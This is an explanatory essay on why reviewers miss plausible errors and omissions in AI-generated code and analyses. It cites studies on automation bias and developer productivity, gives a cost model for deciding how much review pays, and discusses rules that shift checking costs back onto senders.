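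Reviewers can miss plausible errors even when they are warned about them and offered money to find them. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight analyses of sales data. A model had written the code, and the participants saw a plain-language explanation of its method and results. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the best three reviewers would earn a $6 bonus on top of $8. Nobody reliably found the flaws, including some that would have led to bad decisions. Half of the participants didn't notice that a program meant to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 had tried only $1,000.

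Some evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker when experts do work like their own. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing work like their own. Three of the nine did too, and they found much weaker effects. The trials with physicians also used experts, but the cases were invented and half of the advice contained errors, far more than a doctor would normally see.

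A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assessment. A program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, so the doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot's conclusions wholesale. However, this doesn't show how often they would have caught a serious error.

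None of these newer studies involved training a model on human approval, so Wen and colleagues' result has yet to be tested on a current model. The model's age matters less in the medical trials because participants were responding to errors that researchers had planted. Newer models may make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder for reviewers to spot.

### Why an absence is harder to see

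A reviewer can check for false statements one sentence at a time and knows the check is finished at the last sentence. When a requirement is missing, every line may still be correct, as on the leaking order page, and the reviewer has no way to know when they have thought of everything that should be there.

Kaufman and Murali give an example with both kinds of fault. A function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The assertion checks that when the function returns "yes", the list contains such a pair. But it ignores pairs of equal numbers, so it wrongly raises an error for the list 5, 5. It also checks nothing when the function returns "no". A careful reader can find the first fault in the expression `i != j`, but the second is a missing check, so no line of the code contains it.

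Programmers who described their thinking aloud often checked an assertion part by part against the documentation. This is a better way to find errors in what the assertion contains than to notice what is missing. The programmers had some sense of completeness, since their ratings rose with the number of bugs an assertion could detect, but the correlation was only 0.18.

Virk and Liu asked marketing staff to list omitted steps as well as explicit errors, but the participants still flagged faulty logic more often than missing elements. None named the variables that one analysis should have included, and most overlooked that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays. Marketing staff know about holidays, so they didn't miss this for lack of knowledge.

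Developers also missed security problems in *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), where 14 professionals completed a coding task with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just discussed it in an interview. Only two found security problems that the task description hadn't named. One noticed that the program took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could change another person's profile by entering a different number. This flaw is similar to the order page's leak. The other developer asked the model whether any security concerns remained. Years of experience didn't predict who would find a problem.

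The sample is small, and one participant said he wouldn't have accepted the same result in his real job, but Mousavi and colleagues' larger study fits the pattern. Only three of 44 programs contained code that accepted every security certificate, a fault a reader can see, while all 44 lacked a check that the certificate belonged to the right server. The software's default settings partly explain this difference, because they validate certificates but leave the server check to the programmer.

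None of the experiments described here planted equally serious false statements and omissions in the same documents and compared how many of each people found. There is good reason to think omissions are harder to notice, but nobody can yet say how much harder.

### Preparing before the first read

A reviewer can write down the requirements before opening the output. For the order page, a reviewer who has listed "customer A never sees customer B's order" knows to look for the line that enforces it, and can notice that it is missing. If the reviewer writes the list afterwards, the features already on the page are likely to influence it.

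None of these experiments measured whether such a list helps people find more faults. Virk and Liu's results suggest that a general instruction to look for omissions isn't enough, which is a reason to make the list specific. A model can help write the list, but will leave gaps. When Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to improve the developers' code according to security best practices, it corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified security protocols. But it added the missing server check in only 42% of cases, and never mentioned several protections missing from the harder task.

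Reviewers can also attempt the task, or the most important part of it, before seeing the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, but doesn't give the size of the effect. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) offers indirect evidence from a study in which 35 people looked for faults that researchers had inserted into three kinds of code.

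| Code | Faults found | Time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| The participant wrote it alone | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| The participant produced it with a model | 80.0% | 60 seconds |
| The participant had never seen it | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

People who had written the code also remembered what it looked like before the researchers changed it. Someone who makes their own attempt and then reviews a different program wouldn't have that advantage, so the table probably overstates the benefit.

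A partial attempt at an answer before reading the model's is often enough. A physician can note a likely diagnosis, and the shop's developer can write the one condition that decides who may see an order. Writing down the first answer also lets a team measure automation bias as *Stuck on Suggestions* describes, by counting the correct first judgements that people abandon after wrong advice. If a reviewer started with the right answer in ten cases where the model was wrong, and switched to the model's answer in four of them, the rate is 40%.

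### Help while reading

Marking uncertain answers has the best direct evidence. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians and six cases. ChatGPT-5.1 supplied the recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Each rating averaged those of three models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

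The trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure. The benefit also depends on how accurate the lights are. If all three models make the same mistake, a green light gives the physician one more reason to accept it.

Explanations are much less reliable than marks. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, comments that described the assertions brought no overall improvement. Poor comments led to lower accuracy than good ones, and they raised confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier than doing the task alone. A quotation with a page number makes a factual claim easier to check, while a paragraph on why the claim is reasonable only adds more fluent text.

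Dividing the work into smaller pieces has had mixed results. When Virk and Liu split the explanations into numbered steps, eight of nine people noticed that the program had tried only one price, compared with five of ten without the steps. If the steps made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would still occur about one time in 11. The steps didn't help substantially with any other flaw. When each step also included two alternatives, many of them technical, only four of nine people noticed the single price, although the alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks.

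Programmers misjudged half of the faulty assertions in Kaufman and Murali's study, even though the assertions were about as small as code gets. Reviewers who check small pieces separately can also miss faults in how the pieces work together. One reviewer may approve the search function and another the sign-in page, while neither checks that the two use the same customer number.

A team can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting errors in the material they review. Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors and 9 real ones. If the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, the reviewer catches about 60% of errors, so the material had about 9/0.6 = 15 real errors and about 6 remain. The estimate is rough, because 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would leave between 2 and 16 real errors undetected.

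Planted errors measure reviewers' attention, but the experiments above didn't test whether they also improve it. Virk and Liu's reviewers knew to expect mistakes and still missed many. To be useful, planted errors should include omissions as well as wrong dates and misspelt names. For example, someone could delete the ownership check from an order page. The team also needs a record of every planted error so that, before anyone uses the material, it can remove the ones nobody found.

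## What review costs and how much of it to do

A reviewer who writes down requirements, attempts the task first and reads every source may spend longer than the work would have taken by hand. Using a model is worthwhile only if the effort of generating, checking and repairing its output, plus the harm from unnoticed faults, is less than the effort of doing the work by hand.

### The cost of one task

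On average, using a model's output for one task costs

g + r + p·d·f + p·(1 − d)·L

- g is the cost of generation, including the time to write the request and any fee.
- r is the cost of review.
- p is the share of outputs that are faulty.
- d is the share of faulty outputs that the review catches.
- f is the cost of repairing a fault the reviewer has found.
- L is the loss from a fault that nobody finds before someone uses the output.

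Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand (h = 60) and a model takes 5 minutes (g = 5). Three outputs in ten are faulty (p = 0.3), a repair takes 30 minutes (f = 30), and a missed fault leads to 300 minutes of lost time (L = 300). The reviewer can spend 15 minutes and catch 70% of the faults, or 30 minutes and catch 90%.

| Review | Generation and review | Repairs | Missed faults at L = 300 | Total at L = 300 | Total at L = 1,000 |
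|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 90 | 95 | 305 |
| 15 minutes | 20 | 6.3 | 27 | 53.3 | 116.3 |
| 30 minutes | 35 | 8.1 | 9 | 52.1 | 73.1 |

At L = 300, using the model with either review saves 7 or 8 minutes compared with doing the work by hand, but using it without review wastes 35 minutes. At L = 1,000, doing the work by hand is better than using the model, even with the longer review.

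That comparison assumes that handwork has no faults, but the maintainers in METR's study of patches would have rejected many of the human ones too. If *u* is the share of handmade work with a fault that nobody finds, handwork takes h + u·L minutes on average. At u = 5%, that is 75 minutes when L is 300 and 110 when L is 1,000, so the model with a 30-minute review takes less time in both cases. At L = 1,000, handwork takes less time only if *u* is below about 1.3%, so a team has to count its own mistakes as well as the model's to tell which takes less time overall.

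### When more review pays

Extra review costs time, but it turns some losses into repairs. If it adds Δr minutes and raises the share of faults caught by Δd, it pays when

p × Δd × (L − f) > Δr

The first 15 minutes of review in the example save 0.3 × 0.7 × 270 = 56.7 minutes. The next 15 save only 0.3 × 0.2 × 270 = 16.2 minutes, a net gain of 1.2 minutes per task, which becomes a loss if L is below 280. If the longer review also leads the reviewer to question one in ten correct outputs, at 20 minutes each, these false alarms add 0.7 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.4 minutes per task, more than the net gain.

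Where a reviewer spends time can matter more than how long the review takes, because an average loss can hide the most damaging faults. Suppose 25 outputs in 100 have visible faults that each lead to 60 minutes of lost time if missed, and 5 have leaks that each lead to 1,500. The average loss per fault is still 300 minutes. A 15-minute read that catches 80% of the visible faults and 20% of the leaks still catches 70% of all faults. But missed faults now lose 63 minutes per task instead of 27, which raises the total from 53.3 minutes to 89.3. Adding a five-minute test with two customer accounts, which catches 90% of the remaining leaks, reduces the total to 41.4 minutes.

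*L* is the hardest value to estimate, because a few faults can account for most of the loss. If 99 faults in 100 each lose a team 100 minutes and one loses it 20,100, the average is 300. A team with records of 50 faults has a 61% chance of having seen only 100-minute faults, in which case it would put *L* at 100. It would then expect to lose 35 minutes without review and 35.3 with a 15-minute review, including the review time, and conclude that review isn't worth doing. The team should add an estimate for disasters that haven't happened yet. It can estimate *p* from a sample of its own past tasks and *d* from the catch rate on planted errors.

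### Why gibberish hardly counts

A reviewer can spot gibberish in seconds, so *d* is close to 1 and *r* is close to zero, and the usual fix is to run the request again. Suppose three outputs in ten are gibberish and the rest are fine, and each attempt takes 5 minutes to generate and 12 seconds to check. A good output then takes 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 attempts on average, or about 7.4 minutes. Plausible errors at the same rate take more than 50 minutes in the example above, even with review.

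This holds only if something checks the output before anyone relies on it. If a program emails invoices to customers unchecked, *d* is zero and a garbled invoice costs as much as any other missed fault.

### Whether developers finish sooner

Programming has the most evidence about time, and Libnanews' *Developers* summarises one of the larger results. Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company gave randomly selected developers access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Across the three trials, which included 4,867 developers, those who used it completed about 26% more tasks a week. The trials didn't measure the quality of the finished software. Tools then mostly suggested code as people typed.

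METR found the opposite in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). These developers knew their code well, which makes *h* low, and the projects had strict standards, which makes review and repair slow.

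In its follow-up, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers who used newer tools. For ten developers from the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new participants, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include zero change.

METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. People running several agents at once also found it hard to record how long each task took. METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

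Timing work is more reliable than asking people how much time AI saves them. METR (2025) considered its finding that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up far more robust than its finding that AI slowed participants down. In a later survey, METR (2026) found that respondents estimated AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgements, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

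Timing a task measures generation, review and repair, but not what happens after someone accepts the result. Some of METR's participants reported that their code quality, or the amount of testing and documentation they wrote, differed with and without AI. So a task finished faster may have left more problems for later, or a slower one may have produced better work.

### What "almost right" costs

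An almost right answer takes a lot of work to review because the reviewer has to find the part that is wrong. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of programmers, the most common complaint, named by 66%, was AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked when people trust a model's output. Of 14,304 respondents, 48% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", and only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), developers used AI mainly to write code in areas they already knew (67%) and to find bugs (61%), and much less to deploy or run live systems (20%). This is sensible, since familiar code is easy to check and a fault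 in a live system can be expensive. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through Stack Overflow itself, so the percentages may not hold for all programmers.

In other surveys, developers reported working faster but spending more time on review. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* summarises a report on a survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Among regular AI users, 76% said they coded faster and 73% that they were more efficient overall, but 58% said they had to spend more time reviewing AI output and 42% more time correcting or rewriting it. Both can be true, because a developer can spend longer on review and still finish earlier.

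### What happened when one company doubled its output

The strongest case for a real gain comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they got accepted. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

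Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so he and his colleagues compared each developer's change in output with that of coworkers whose AI use had not changed over the same months. On this more cautious estimate, AI multiplied output by 1.46.

The researchers also looked for signs that developers had met the target by splitting up their work or padding it, and found little evidence of either. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features per developer rose 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, while routine maintenance grew no faster than the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose most for people who used AI heavily, and kept rising the longer they used it.

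The size of the effect is still uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The basic method gave an average gain of 42% over all the months after a developer started. Two stricter methods gave 14% and 18%. Neither result was statistically significant at the usual level, though both methods tend to understate an effect that grows over time. The company also suited AI tools unusually well, with no limit on tool spending and many new projects. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

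Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. At a labour cost of $60 an hour, $19 buys 19 minutes of a developer's time, nearly four times the 5 minutes allowed for generation in the example.

Most of the strain fell on review. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests without human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99 for every 100 pull requests the company had originally.

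Skipping human review can be the right choice for a change that would do little harm if faulty. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip it, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

The company's quality figures hardly changed. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and the share accepted gradually fell from 91% to 85%, which the paper describes as essentially flat. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault, and the leaking order page could run for months unnoticed, so the study can't show what the missed faults cost.

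Data from other companies are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites figures on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that measures engineering work. The individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains.

Few companies collect the figures they would need to decide how much review to do. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, reported by Inc. Russia, 45% called code review the main obstacle to releasing software on time. Thirty per cent said their companies tracked spending on AI tokens, but only 22% said their companies tracked the defects that got past review and were found after release.

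### From more code to more software

The code in a pull request must be released before customers can use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

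| Measure | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks in the work people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

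A simplified version of their model shows what that implies. Let *A* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort that goes into turning it into a product, both starting at 1. If the two count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With 2.8 times as much code and the same human effort, output rises by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. If human effort also increases by 20%, output rises by 47% with 2.8 times the code. The equal weights are invented, so these percentages can't be used to predict a particular company's output, but they show why a team with plenty of generated code may gain more from adding a reviewer than from adding an agent.

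A 30% rise in releases is still a substantial gain, and the true gain may be larger if each release contains more. App stores provide weaker evidence of a gain. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

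### When somebody else does the checking

The formula adds up everyone's costs, but the person who sends the output usually considers only their own. Suppose the sender bears a tenth of the loss from a missed fault and other people bear the rest. With L = 1,000 and the other values as before, the costs divide like this:

| Sender's review | Cost to the sender | Cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
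| None | 35 | 270 | 305 |
| 15 minutes | 35.3 | 81 | 116.3 |
| 30 minutes | 46.1 | 27 | 73.1 |

The sender spends the least time by skipping review. Compared with the 30-minute review, this saves the sender 11 minutes but takes 243 more minutes of other people's time. This can happen even if the sender is neither malicious nor careless.

Office workers call a document "workslop" when it looks finished but leaves the thinking to its recipients. Suppose an employee has a model write a report in 5 minutes instead of an hour and sends it unread to six colleagues. If each spends 20 minutes working out that the figures don't support the recommendation, the sender has saved 55 minutes but the recipients have spent 120, so the company has lost 65 minutes overall. The employee would still look more productive if the company counted only reports sent.

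Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, face the same problem with patches from strangers. Suppose a good patch is worth two hours of work to a project, and any patch takes 30 minutes to review. If half the patches are good, each review gains the project an hour of work on average, which justifies the 30 minutes. If a flood of generated patches lowers the share to one in ten, each review gains only 12 minutes of work and still takes 30 minutes. The maintainers would then do better to ignore patches from strangers altogether, and people who wrote good ones by hand would lose out too.

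Some projects seem to accept the risk instead of reviewing the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source pull requests, found that 67.5% of the pull requests people made with AI came from contributors who didn't own any of the code. Most pull requests made this way closed without an explicit review. Contributions from people with little ownership also went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

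Open-source AI projects show a smaller gap. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories and counts a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author gave it a formal review. The rate was about 80% for pull requests without traceable AI use and typically about 8 points lower for those with it. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI can't fully explain why it is so low.

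Journal referees are usually unpaid, and each repeats the others' work. If a paper has 50 references and looking one up takes 2 minutes, four referees who each check them all spend 400 minutes in total. The author could check them once in 100 minutes, or less with the sources already open. Referees mostly don't check references, which is one reason the published papers described earlier contained invented ones.

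When one side in a court case doesn't check its citations, a careful opposing lawyer looks them up and bills their own client for the time. The judge then spends more time on a hearing about any errors.

### Rules that move the cost back

A recipient can penalise senders for missed faults, make them do the checking themselves, or limit how much they can send. Courts mostly use penalties. In *Flycatcher*, for instance, the judge had the opposing lawyer apply for his fees.

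With the values in the table, a sender gains from extending the review from 15 minutes to 30 only if a missed fault loses them more than 280 minutes. They already lose 100, so a penalty has to add more than 180. If recipients find and punish only one fault in ten, the penalty has to exceed 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours of the sender's time. Mild penalties are therefore effective only where somebody checks most submissions, and that checking is the work the rule was meant to reduce. Heavy penalties can ruin a person who made an honest mistake, and people without lawyers may be unable to pay them.

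It is often better to require evidence that is quick to check. A journal can ask for a link and a supporting quotation for every reference, a court can ask for copies of the cited pages, and a software project can ask for a test that fails before the patch and passes after it. The sender does the work once, and the recipient needs a minute instead of half an hour. The recipient still has to compare a few quotations with their sources, and the project should run the test itself instead of trusting a pasted result.

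A recipient can also announce that it will stop reading at the first serious fault, so that it spends only as long on a faulty submission as it takes to find one. An editor who finds one invented reference returns the paper without checking the rest. arXiv's one-year ban goes further by restricting later submissions. For such a rule to be fair, the submitter needs a right of reply, in case the reference is real.

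Limits on volume protect the recipient before any checking begins. A project can allow newcomers one open pull request at a time, or ask for a deposit and return it unless the submission is plainly unchecked. Suppose someone spends 5 minutes generating a patch, has a 10% chance of acceptance and values acceptance at 60 minutes. They expect to gain 0.1 × 60 − 5 = 1 minute, so they send it, and perhaps many more like it. A deposit worth 10 minutes, lost on rejection, turns that gain into an expected loss of 8 minutes. Someone who spends an hour on a patch, has a 70% chance of acceptance and values it at 120 minutes expects to gain 24 minutes without the deposit, and would still gain 21 if the project kept the deposit after every rejection. A cash deposit would be harder on people with little money, so a limit on open submissions is fairer.

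A rule that senders must disclose their use of AI is less useful than a signed statement that a named person has read the work, opened its sources and can answer questions about it. Careful people will follow a disclosure rule but careless people may not, and a recipient can't tell from a disclosure whether anyone checked the output. The signed statement applies equally to work done without AI, and a recipient can test it by asking the sender to explain one decision.

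Within a company, managers can count reviewers' time as part of the time a task takes. A developer who produces twice as many changes but doubles everyone else's reading then no longer looks twice as productive. He and colleagues suggest setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, as well as for output. In the LeadDev survey, only 14% of respondents said they had clear rules for reviewing generated code and applied them consistently.
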